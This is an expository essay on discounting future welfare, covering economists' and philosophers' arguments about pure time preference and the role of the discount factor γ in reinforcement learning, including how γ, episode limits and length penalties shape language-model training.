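In some other cases the planner can compare running totals of wellbeing and prefer a stream whose total, from some date onwards, never falls behind the other's. Economists call this the overtaking criterion. It treats generations equally but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. For example, if one stream runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the other runs 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, the two totals keep overtaking each other.

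Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked what follows if a planner can give every endless programme of consumption a value. He made five assumptions about those values:

- **Continuity:** a slight change to a programme changes its value only slightly.
- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- **Independence:** the ranking of options for one part of a programme doesn't depend on what the rest of it contains.
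- **Stationarity:** if two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Limits:** there is a best programme and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that together these imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes, although none of them refers to it. The reason is easiest to see when the value is a weighted sum. Stationarity then makes each period's weight a fixed multiple, β, of the one before. If β were 1, raising each of the first n periods from bad to good would add n times the same amount, so the total could grow without limit as n increased. But no programme can have a higher value than the best one, so β must be less than 1.

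The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* treats sensitivity as an ethical requirement because it stops the planner from ignoring one generation among infinitely many. It concludes that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all. That conclusion is too strong, because under the overtaking criterion, helping one generation without harming any other always makes a stream better. But a tiny gain for every later generation can still outweigh one generation's ruin, which was Arrow's complaint.

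The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no way of valuing endless streams of wellbeing can meet three conditions at once: it is continuous, it treats generations equally, and it counts a stream as better if someone gains and nobody loses. He credited the result to Menahem Yaari.

To see why, suppose an endless stream in which every fraction between 0 and 1 is some generation's level of wellbeing, and the first generation has 0.2. Raising the first generation to 0.8 and leaving everyone else alone makes the stream better. Suppose the planner instead only reshuffles the original levels. The first generation gets 0.8, the generation that had 0.8 gets 0.7, the one that had 0.7 gets 0.6, and so on, until the one that had 0.3 gets the first generation's old 0.2. Under equal treatment, this reshuffled stream is exactly as good as the original. Yet no generation in it is more than 0.1 away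 from its level in the improved stream, and the planner can make that gap as small as they like by using smaller steps. By continuity, the improved stream must then have the same value as the original, which contradicts the claim that it is better. With finitely many generations, the steps can't keep shrinking, so the conflict disappears.

Some impatience is therefore hard to avoid for anyone who wants a single well-behaved formula for an infinite future. But the proofs don't show that equal treatment is the condition to give up. A planner could instead drop continuity or accept that some streams can't be ranked, and either seems easier to accept than the view that a child's pain matters less because of its date. The proofs also don't determine the size of ρ. A rate of a billionth of a percent meets Koopmans's conditions as well as 3% does, so the proofs can't justify choosing 1.5%. And if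 the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some minimum, that risk makes the weights shrink even if the planner has no preference about time.

### Favouring people close to us

Most people think a mother may save her own child before a stranger's. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, considers whether such partiality could justify discounting benefits to our descendants, who become less closely related to us with each generation. By the usual measure, relatedness is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. If generations are 30 years apart, halving the weight with each one amounts to a discount rate of about 2.3% a year.

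Parfit had two objections to this kind of argument. Parents may give their own children extra benefits, but that doesn't entitle them to seriously harm strangers, as people might do by leaving dangerous waste behind. Partiality also levels off. Hardly anyone cares less about a descendant twelve generations away than about one eleven generations away, so the weight given to later generations shouldn't keep falling towards zero.

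The argument has another weakness when a government uses it. Someone born three generations from now will have eight great-grandparents in today's generation, each related to them by an eighth, which adds up to 1. A generation later, there will be sixteen ancestors related by a sixteenth, and the total will still be 1. If family feeling is proportional to relatedness, citizens' combined family feeling toward each future person doesn't decline over generations, so it gives a government no reason to discount. Partiality may well permit one family to look after its own grandchildren first, but it gives much weaker support to a discount rate for a whole country.

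### What the public prefers

Weitzman's complaint about philosopher-kings was a democratic argument for following citizens' existing time preferences. Koopmans associated this view with the economist Peter Bauer, who favoured whatever balance between generations results from people's own saving. The economist Stephen Marglin called the alternative "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences". *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2026) starts from the observation that citizens prefer policies that bring benefits sooner, which creates difficulties for legislators who want to protect future generations.

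Cowen and Parfit answer that whether people are right to care less about the future is a separate question from what a government should do if they care less. A poll showing that other voters are impatient doesn't help a voter decide how much later generations matter. The democratic argument may still limit what officials can impose, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be impatient.

It is also unclear which preference the government would follow. Ramsey himself discounted the future in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) gives the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in his article. If so, an official who inferred his views on public policy from his private attitude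 would have been wrong. Private attitudes are also hard to measure. The experiments that Frederick and colleagues reviewed produced annual discount rates from −6% to infinity.

### Time or social distance?

Greene argues that both sides are arguing about the wrong preference. People want their own pleasures soon, but experiments find that this bias shrinks or disappears when they choose for somebody else. The bias also seems to depend on the experience of waiting. Greene imagines someone who can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, and who will spend those ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber. The delay then hardly seems to matter. When a government chooses between benefiting people born in 2050 and people born in 2150, nobody experiences the extra century as a wait.

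Greene suggests that people care less about future generations because they feel socially distant from them. Cleopatra would presumably have cared as little about a commoner in 1522 as about one in 2022, though she might have given up a dessert to benefit a future queen. A constant ρ can't describe that attitude, because at 1% a year she would give the commoner in 1522 roughly 145 times as much weight as the one in 2022.

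Psychologists have begun to measure social distance directly. They ask people to imagine ranking the 100 people closest to them, then to choose between, for example, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. The value people place on the other person's reward falls along a hyperbolic curve as the rank gets more distant. Greene would like economists to eventually base their discounting on such data. That would apply answers about friends and acquaintances far beyond those relationships, and Greene accepts that research into what makes people feel close is only beginning.

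An infinite population living all at once would raise the same problem about sharing finite resources as an infinite future does, and nobody would solve it by discounting people according to how many miles away they live. Greene thinks social closeness is a less arbitrary reason for favouring someone than the date when they live, and would sooner allow a very slight preference on that basis. But justifying a positive ρ this way makes it harder to defend in public, because a government would have to say that it counts some people for less because its citizens feel less close to them. Greene points out that anyone who, like Stern, also rejects the preference for socially close people can keep the same policy recommendations.

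## Is the discount factor in reinforcement learning a judgment about value?

Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit argued against pure time preference, and an economist who chooses a positive rate has to answer their arguments. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 for technical reasons rarely has to defend the choice. Whether it is also a value judgment depends on what γ does in the mathematics and on whether a different γ would change the agent's behavior.

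### The Bellman equation

The return from any step is the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after it:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

To work out how good a situation is, an agent therefore doesn't need to add up an endless series. It needs only the next reward and an estimate of how good the next situation will be. Richard Bellman built this idea into an equation in the 1950s. If V(s) is the highest expected return available from situation s, then

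V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a, and s′ is the situation that follows.

Rawat illustrates it with a manager who looks after a bus engine. In each period, an engine with low mileage earns 1 and has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage engine. A high-mileage engine earns only 0.2 and stays as it is. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one for the next period. If the manager replaces every high-mileage engine, and γ is 0.9, the values are

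V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(low) + 0.5 V(high)]

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 V(low)

The solution is about 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high mileage. Keeping the worn engine for one more period would be worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08, so the manager is right to replace it.

### Why engineers set γ below 1

One reason to set the discount factor γ below 1 is to keep the total reward finite. Over the long run, a manager who replaces worn engines earns an average of 0.5 per period, and one who never replaces them earns 0.2. If the business never ends and γ is 1, both totals are infinite, so they don't show which manager does better.

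Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. A common method is to guess every value, put the guesses into the right-hand side and use the results as the next guesses. The guesses appear only in the part that γ multiplies, so if they are wrong by at most 10 and γ is 0.9, the next ones are wrong by at most 9. Rawat credits the mathematician David Blackwell with proving in 1965 that the error shrinks this way very generally. Cutting the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 rounds when γ is 0.9, about 460 when it is 0.99 and about 4,600 when it is 0.999, but the error is not guaranteed to shrink when γ is 1.

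Discounting also makes estimates less noisy. An agent that learns from experience judges an action partly by the rewards that followed it, and many of those rewards depend on later chance events. If every reward contains independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted sum is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), so it is almost ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), Dewanto and Gallagher note that reducing noise this way also biases the estimates against actions whose rewards come late.

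An agent with little data can even do better at a long-term task by using a lower γ. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguished the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and determines the agent's score, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to plan. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and fixed the evaluation factor at 0.99. The agent estimated how each problem worked from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. With few runs, it could score better by planning with a factor well below 0.99. The best guidance factor tended to rise as the data increased.

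Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. A planner with γ = 0 uses only immediate rewards, so if those rewards are known and there are no ties, it can reach only one policy. With γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal, depending on the planner's estimates of which situations follow which. A few misleading observations can then lead it to a bad policy.

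Statisticians often prevent overfitting with a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler solutions. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding such a penalty. An engineer who added the penalty would probably not think of it as a view about the future, even though the agent would learn the same thing as it would with a lower γ.

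A discount factor can also represent the chance that a run stops, much as the Stern Review's ρ represents the risk of extinction. For a robot with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, γ would be 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant factor may be inaccurate if the risk depends on the robot's situation or actions. If stairs are more dangerous than flat floors but the designers use 0.99 everywhere, the robot won't factor the extra danger into its choice of route.

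### The same γ decides what the agent chooses

Apart from the risk of stopping, these reasons concern arithmetic and data, not how much a later reward matters. But γ enters the Bellman equation the same way whatever the engineer's reason for choosing it.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after 20 steps, and the choice affects nothing else. Waiting is worth 2γ²⁰, which is more than 1 only if γ is above (1/2)^(1/20), or about 0.966.

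| γ | Value now of 2 after 20 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.24 | Take 1 now |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | Take 1 now |
| 0.97 | 1.09 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 1.64 | Wait |

Tannira and Bettencourt show that waiting is best as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. This general rule gives the same answer, since a reward that doubles in 20 steps grows by about 3.5% per step, and a discount factor of 0.966 corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.5%.

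An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to make training more stable has therefore reversed the agent's choice, perhaps without knowing that the agent would face it. Lowering γ to 0.97 would not have changed the choice. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that if a problem has finitely many situations and actions, the possible values of γ divide into a finite number of ranges, each with a policy that is best throughout it. For the bus engine, the boundary is about 0.609. Below that, the best policy is never to replace a worn engine, because the cost of 0.5 is immediate and the extra earnings come later.

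The discount factor also affects whether an agent tries to find things out. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe option and a risky one that turns out to be either good or worthless. Suppose, for example, that the safe option gives a reward of 0.6 every time, and the risky one has a 10% chance of giving 1 every time and otherwise gives nothing. One try reveals which. On average, that try yields 0.5 less than the safe option, but what the agent learns raises the expected reward on every later step by 0.04. At γ = 0.9 those later gains are worth 0.36, so the agent never tries the risky option. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 3.96, so it does.

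An engineer could reply, and would be partly right, that γ means nothing apart from the rewards. At γ = 0.95, an agent that could take a reward of 1 now will wait 20 steps for a reward of 3 but not for a reward of 2, so an engineer who wants a patient agent can raise late rewards and leave γ alone. But this defence requires someone to have set the rewards with the discounting in mind. If the rewards count something that matters outside the agent, such as money saved or patients treated, then γ determines how much a later patient counts relative to an earlier one.

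### Does rationality require a fixed discount factor?

A fixed γ would be easier to defend if every rational agent had to have one. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) tests whether they must by deriving the form of discounting that follows from seven axioms about an agent's preferences.

Four of the axioms are standard in the theory of choice under risk. If the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't prefer B to A. If it prefers neither A to B nor B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C. Mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

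The other axioms deal with plans. Two plans that produce identical behaviour are equally good. Taking an action doesn't change how the agent ranks plans for what to do afterwards. If the agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows, so events in the very distant future can't dominate. Pitis also assumes that the agent's preferences depend on its current situation but not on the date or how it got there.

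From these, Pitis derives an equation very like Bellman's:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′)

Here U is the value of taking action a and then following some plan. Unlike the usual constant, the discount factor Γ can vary with the situation and the action. It can even be above 1, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. Walking the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. No model with a fixed discount factor γ and one state for each path can reproduce all of Pitis's values.

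A few assumed numbers reproduce the conflict. Suppose an agent on the middle path gets 80 if it jumps down at once and 70 if it takes one more step first. If γ is 0.9, that extra step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80, or −2, so a whole life on the middle path is worth −20. If the matching figures for the high path are 70 and 60, each step there has a reward of −3, and a whole life on it is worth −30. The model therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, although the agent actually values a life on the middle path at 0 and one on the high path at 50. Changing γ doesn't help, because with these numbers the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path at every γ below 1. A factor of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path, with rewards of 0 and 25 per step, fits all the values.

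A discount factor above 1 can describe an ordinary preference. A good dinner may be worth 10 more than a poor one to someone who starts at the restaurant, and 12 more to someone who has a long walk there first. The factor for the walk is then 1.2. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier ruled out such factors because repeating the step forever would make the values grow without limit. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible, such as playing the same opening move in chess repeatedly, and that an agent needs no preferences about them. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economists Stachurski and Zhang similarly let the factor depend on the state of the economy and require it to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

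A fixed γ satisfies all seven axioms, so it isn't irrational, but the axioms don't require it. This matters when researchers use a fixed γ to model what people want. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some set of rewards gives the model the same best policy as the person, with the same value. The model can still rank the other policies wrongly, as it does on the cliff. An agent in a complicated world may never find the best policy, and if it uses the model to choose between two imperfect ones, it could pick the one the person likes less.

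The cliff example relies on comparing walks that start on different paths, a choice the agent never faces. Pitis imagines the agent's designer making that choice, and admits there is no obvious way to find out people's preferences about such things. So the result gives good reason to doubt that one γ fits human preferences, but little help in finding the right factors. People would struggle to state even a single γ accurately. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless steady reward by more than 10%.

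### Koopmans's factor and the engineer's

Koopmans arrived at a discount factor below 1 by asking what a planner's preferences would have to be like, whereas reinforcement learning engineers use one so that their algorithm gives a finite answer.

Rawat traces this to a difference between two research cultures. Economists mostly try to discover what people want and how the world works, so they estimate the discount factor. If they get β wrong, they have misdescribed someone, and that person's choices can provide evidence of the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. They can try several values of γ and keep the one that trains the best agent, and γ isn't supposed to match any person's patience.

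Rawat mentions Pitis as giving the engineers' factor a basis in axioms. That basis is weaker than Koopmans's. Pitis's requirement that plans stay consistent resembles Koopmans's stationarity and has the advantage of covering uncertain outcomes. But Koopmans's conditions lead to a single constant factor when value is a weighted sum. Pitis's conditions allow the factor to vary, so they don't justify the usual practice of choosing one γ for a whole task.

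### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Researchers who distrust γ can avoid it, for example by maximising average reward, which is the reward per step over an endless run. In the bus engine example, replacing worn engines averages 0.5 per step and not replacing them averages 0.2, so by this measure the manager should replace them.

Average reward treats all late steps alike, which removes the bias towards the present. But Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average ignores anything the agent earns in a finite time. A manager who loses a million in the first year and then earns 0.5 per period forever has the same average as one who earns 0.5 from the start. Similarly, an agent that maximizes only the average has no reason to prefer either option in the one-off choice between 1 now and 2 after 20 steps, because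 neither affects the average.

Blackwell proposed a stricter test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy always has the highest possible average reward, and the test also separates many policies that tie on average reward. In the one-off choice, a Blackwell-optimal policy waits for the reward of 2, because waiting is better at every γ above 0.966. Between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 later, it takes the earlier one.

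Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that every finite problem has a Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is best for a γ above it is also Blackwell-optimal. For the bus engine, this factor is the boundary of 0.609, so an engineer who uses 0.9 or 0.99 gets the same policy as one who refuses to discount. They also show how to calculate a safe upper bound when the rewards and probabilities are known fractions, but a learning agent usually doesn't know them in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83 in a task where an agent had to cross a grid, but the value changed from one version of a task to another. In their tests, a γ that was too low produced worse policies, and a higher one slowed learning.

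The criteria treat earlier and later steps very differently when a permanent gain requires a sacrifice. In the last column of the table, the agent can give up 100 now to gain 0.01 on every later step.

| Criterion | 1 now or 2 after 20 steps | Lose 100 now to gain 0.01 per step forever |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | Takes 1 now | Refuses, because the gain is worth 0.19 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Waits | Refuses, because the gain is worth 0.99 |
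| Average reward | Either | Accepts |
| Blackwell optimality | Waits | Accepts |

Arrow's objection to a zero rate of pure time preference applies to the bottom two rows. If different people receive the early and late rewards, average reward and Blackwell optimality can require the early recipients to give up almost everything. A low γ, however, lets the early recipients ignore the later recipients almost completely.

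### Is discounting a coherent goal at all?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, go further and argue that discounting doesn't define a goal for large endless tasks, such as routing internet traffic. A policy is usually defined as optimal if, from every situation, its discounted value is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy always exists in a small problem, but in a large one the agent has to use function approximation, which means representing its policy with a formula or neural network that can't express every possible policy. The policy that is best from every situation may be one the agent can't represent.

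The agent then has to choose among policies that are each better in some situations and worse in others. One policy might be worth 10 from situation A and 2 from situation B, while another is worth 6 from A and 7 from B. The usual definition doesn't rank them, so to get a ranking, someone has to decide how much each situation counts.

Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each situation by how often the agent is in it. With those weights, γ no longer affects which policy is best, and the goal becomes maximizing average reward. They reject counting only the situations in which the agent starts, because this gives "undue importance" to the early part of an endless task, and the agent may never return to those situations.

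A single reward late in a long run shows why. Suppose we calculate the discounted value at every step and average the results. The reward counts in full at the step just before it arrives, γ times as much one step earlier, γ² times as much one step before that, and so on. These weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ) no matter when the late reward comes, so the average counts all late rewards equally, even though each step discounts its own future.

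Most ordinary training methods choose the action with the highest discounted value from the current situation, so they don't maximise average reward for every γ. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a reward of 1 at once or 2 after five steps, and its choice depends on γ. They say that for such methods γ "actually changes the problem being solved". Raising γ towards 1 would eventually give the policy that maximises average reward, but the learning methods become unstable before anyone can be sure that γ is high enough.

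The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", claims too much. If an engineer scores policies only from the starting situations, every policy gets a single number, and finding the policy with the highest number is an optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues reject this approach because they think the start of an agent's run deserves no special importance, which is itself a judgment about fairness between earlier and later steps. That judgment is reasonable for a traffic router that runs for years. It has less force for tasks that end, where they accept that the sum of rewards is a natural goal. Language-model training usually consists of such tasks.

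### Learning aid or goal?

Whether an agent's impatience is a mistake depends on what the discount factor γ is for. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when it describes something in the task, such as an interest rate or a risk of failure, and artificial when it is part of the method for solving the task. Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction between an evaluation factor, used to score the agent's behavior, and a guidance factor, used in planning.

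The best evidence of whether γ is a judgment about value is usually how the developers score the finished agent. If they add up its rewards without discounting, γ was a learning aid. Dewanto and Gallagher say this is how researchers typically measure final performance, even when they trained the agent with γ below 1. OpenAI Five is a clear example of γ as a learning aid, because its developers wanted it to win matches and a longer horizon helped it win more.

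Developers' reasons for changing γ also help show what it represents. More data or a more stable algorithm would give them good reason to raise a factor that was only a learning aid, but not one that stood for a 5% interest rate. They would have to recalculate the interest-based factor if the agent started making decisions every hour instead of every day. An engineer who keeps γ at 0.99 when the length of a step changes is probably not using it to represent anyone's time preference.

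The answers to these questions show what the developers intended, but that intention doesn't change what the agent does. A manager trained with γ = 0.6 leaves the worn engine in the bus whether 0.6 was a considered view or a way to speed up training. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a policy forever when it is suboptimal because someone chose the wrong criterion. If γ was a learning aid, the developers can discover the problem by their own standard, because the undiscounted score will be 0.2 per period when 0.5 was possible. If γ defines the goal, the score is discounted in the same way, and the agent will pass the test. The developers then have to defend their choice of γ, as Stern and Nordhaus had to defend their discount rates.

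## What discounting and time limits are language models trained with?

Developers of language models seldom discount future rewards, so they rarely have to defend a discount factor. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all frameworks for training language models by reinforcement learning set γ to 1, and that researchers have rarely explored other values.

The single reward at the end of a T-token response has a weight of γ^(T−1) at the first token. With γ = 1, a correct answer is worth the same after 50 tokens as after 5,000. If γ were 0.999 per token, it would be worth 0.95 after 50 tokens and less than 0.01 after 5,000.

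Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, makes it hard to use a discount factor (γ) other than 1. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Many agent tasks take several turns. In each turn, the model acts, perhaps by calling a tool, and then sees the result. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM* that researchers who apply GRPO to such tasks treat the whole interaction as one action. Every turn then receives the same credit, which effectively fixes γ at 1.

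### The end of the episode as a cut-off

With γ = 1, training weights rewards equally whenever they arrive within an episode and gives no weight to anything after it. Suppose a coding agent has a limit of 50 turns, and its reward depends on tests that run at the end. If a mistake at turn 2 makes the tests fail, it counts in full despite the 48-turn delay, but a mistake that first causes trouble when a customer uses the program next month doesn't count.

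The cut-off works as a deadline. An exponential discounter always looks the same distance ahead, but an agent with a fixed limit has less future to consider as the episode goes on. At turn 45 of 50, only five more turns can affect its reward. When the episode is a single response, the model partly sets the deadline, because the episode ends when it produces an end-of-text token. Yang and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since in most reinforcement learning the environment determines when an episode ends.

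Later consequences can still affect the reward through the rater's predictions. A rater who compares two pieces of pension advice may prefer the one that seems likely to leave the reader better off in 2060. Training then rewards the model for what the rater expects to happen in 2060, weighted by how much the rater cares about it. If the rater is wrong, the actual outcome in 2060 can't correct the reward. A rating of a single reply can also miss much nearer consequences. If a confusing answer leads the user to ask three more questions, its score doesn't account for them unless the rater predicted them.

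### Limits on turns and length

The cut-off varies widely. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allowed agents 50 turns for tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps, and 30 turns in a second environment. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) allowed three turns for maths problems that a model solved by writing and running code. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who use GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient. A lower γ could have served the same purpose.

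The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is another limit. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a window of about 16,000 tokens. Both models' reasoning grew longer until it reached the limit, and their accuracy then fell because many responses ran out of room for an answer. The share of overlong responses levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the window discourages length, even when the reward includes no rule about length.

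Developers often also add an explicit length penalty, mainly because long responses are slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues describe several designs. ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and lowers the limit with each round of training. DAPO penalises a response more the further it runs past a threshold. LCPO states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. LEASH raises the penalty during training when responses are too long and lowers it when they are short.

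A penalty can also treat right and wrong answers differently. In Yeo and colleagues' main design, a correct answer received a reward close to 2 if it was very short and close to 1 if it nearly filled the available space. A wrong answer received close to -10 if it was very short and close to 0 if it was very long, which encouraged the model to keep thinking when it was unsure. A response that ran out of space received -10. When Yeo and colleagues instead gave longer correct answers a higher reward, responses became far longer.

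Some pressure on length is harder to see because it comes from the training algorithm, not the reward. In PPO, a common algorithm, the setting λ controls how far back from the end of a response the credit for a surprising result spreads. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, say that engineers often combine γ = 1 with λ = 0.95. A token 100 places before the end then gets less than 1% of the last token's credit. However long the response is, the total credit is at most 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, times the last token's credit. PPO averages over all the tokens, so the average credit per token falls from about 0.1 of the last token's credit in a 200-token response to 0.01 in a 2,000-token one.

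This favours short responses when the answer is correct, because their average credit is higher, and long ones when it is wrong, because they spread the penalty more thinly. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and the PPO loss fell as the responses got longer. Their mathematical argument assumes that the algorithm's estimate of success changes only slightly from token to token, so it describes a tendency more than a rule. But it does mean that training with γ = 1 can still favour some lengths over others.

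### When giving up early earns more

Discounting by turn can make a worse strategy look better. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task, and γ is 0.95 per turn. The first turn receives credit of 0.95⁹, or 0.63, if the agent succeeds on turn 10, but only 0.95²⁹, or 0.23, if it succeeds on turn 30. The agent can either stop at turn 10 with a 50% chance of having succeeded, or continue to turn 30 for a 90% chance.

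| γ per turn | Stop at turn 10 (50% chance) | Persist to turn 30 (90% chance) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Persist |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.67 | Persist |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.20 | Stop |

At γ = 0.95, stopping would be better even if persisting were certain to succeed, because success at turn 30 is worth only 0.23. Stopping and persisting are equally good when γ is about 0.971.

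Success here is all or nothing, and it may be worth as much to the user on turn 30 as on turn 10. If so, the agent has learned to fail more often in order to finish sooner. If every turn costs the user money or tries their patience, some preference for finishing sooner is reasonable, but a discount of 5% per turn would need its own justification.

### Lower γ can remove waste

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and never needs more than six. Lower values of the discount factor γ led to fewer turns, and the average approached log₂(50), or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues treat as the optimum.

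In their example games, the model with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23 before correctly settling on 22. With γ = 0.999, it started with 14 and 22 and used all ten of its guesses, including one on a number it had already tried. At 0.9, the first turn gets credit of 0.59 for a reward on the sixth turn and 0.39 for a reward on the tenth. At 0.999, the two are almost equal, so the model had very little incentive to be quick.

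Patience doesn't fully explain the result in the second game, though. A patient agent with ten guesses should also use binary search, because it guarantees success. The lower γ probably helped the model find a good strategy, as well as increasing the incentive to finish quickly. In the previous section's terms, γ was at least partly a learning aid.

Written reasoning can also contain unnecessary tokens. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average response of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, its average response fell from 491 tokens to 385 and its accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. Llama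 3 8B also wrote shorter responses on both sets, with almost no change in accuracy.

Their theory explains how this can happen. If a strategy succeeds with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its discounted value when γ is close to 1 is roughly

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Each extra step reduces the value by a fraction 1 − γ, so discounting is nearly the same as a small penalty per token. If that penalty is small enough, the strategy with the highest p is always best, and length matters only between strategies that succeed equally often. This is Blackwell optimality applied to a task that ends. If γ is too low, the penalty can outweigh a difference in p, as in the example of turns 10 and 30. When Ayoub and colleagues tried a range of discount factors on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, more discounting reliably shortened its responses, and too much lowered its accuracy.

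The equal accuracy in their main results partly reflects how they chose γ. For each model and dataset, they considered only discount factors that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results show that some γ below 1 can save tokens with little loss of accuracy, but they don't establish that any particular value is safe. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1% when they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

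### Lower γ can remove necessary work

Ma and colleagues found a much larger disadvantage in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps. A typical request is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all other alarms. A program checks each requirement. They ran these checks after every turn, so the model received part of its reward as it made progress and the rest for completing the whole task. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (a rough measure of size).

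Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 per turn reduced the share of tasks completed from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. These are averages over three training runs. The results at 0.95 varied considerably between runs, but for the two larger models the drop exceeds that variation. The two larger models also did worse with discounting under a different training method, GiGPO.

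Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". When an agent adds a turn, every earlier turn gets 5% less credit for the rewards that follow the added turn, whether that turn changes nothing or is a careful check. When all eight attempts at a task had succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases, compared with at most 16% when they recalculated the credit with γ = 1.

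Results for the 9-billion-parameter model show what the tax did to tasks of different difficulty:

| Difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the discounted model used about seven fewer turns and succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues say the losses were concentrated on medium and hard tasks. That description fits the smallest model better, because its success on easy tasks barely changed, while this model's fell by almost seven points.

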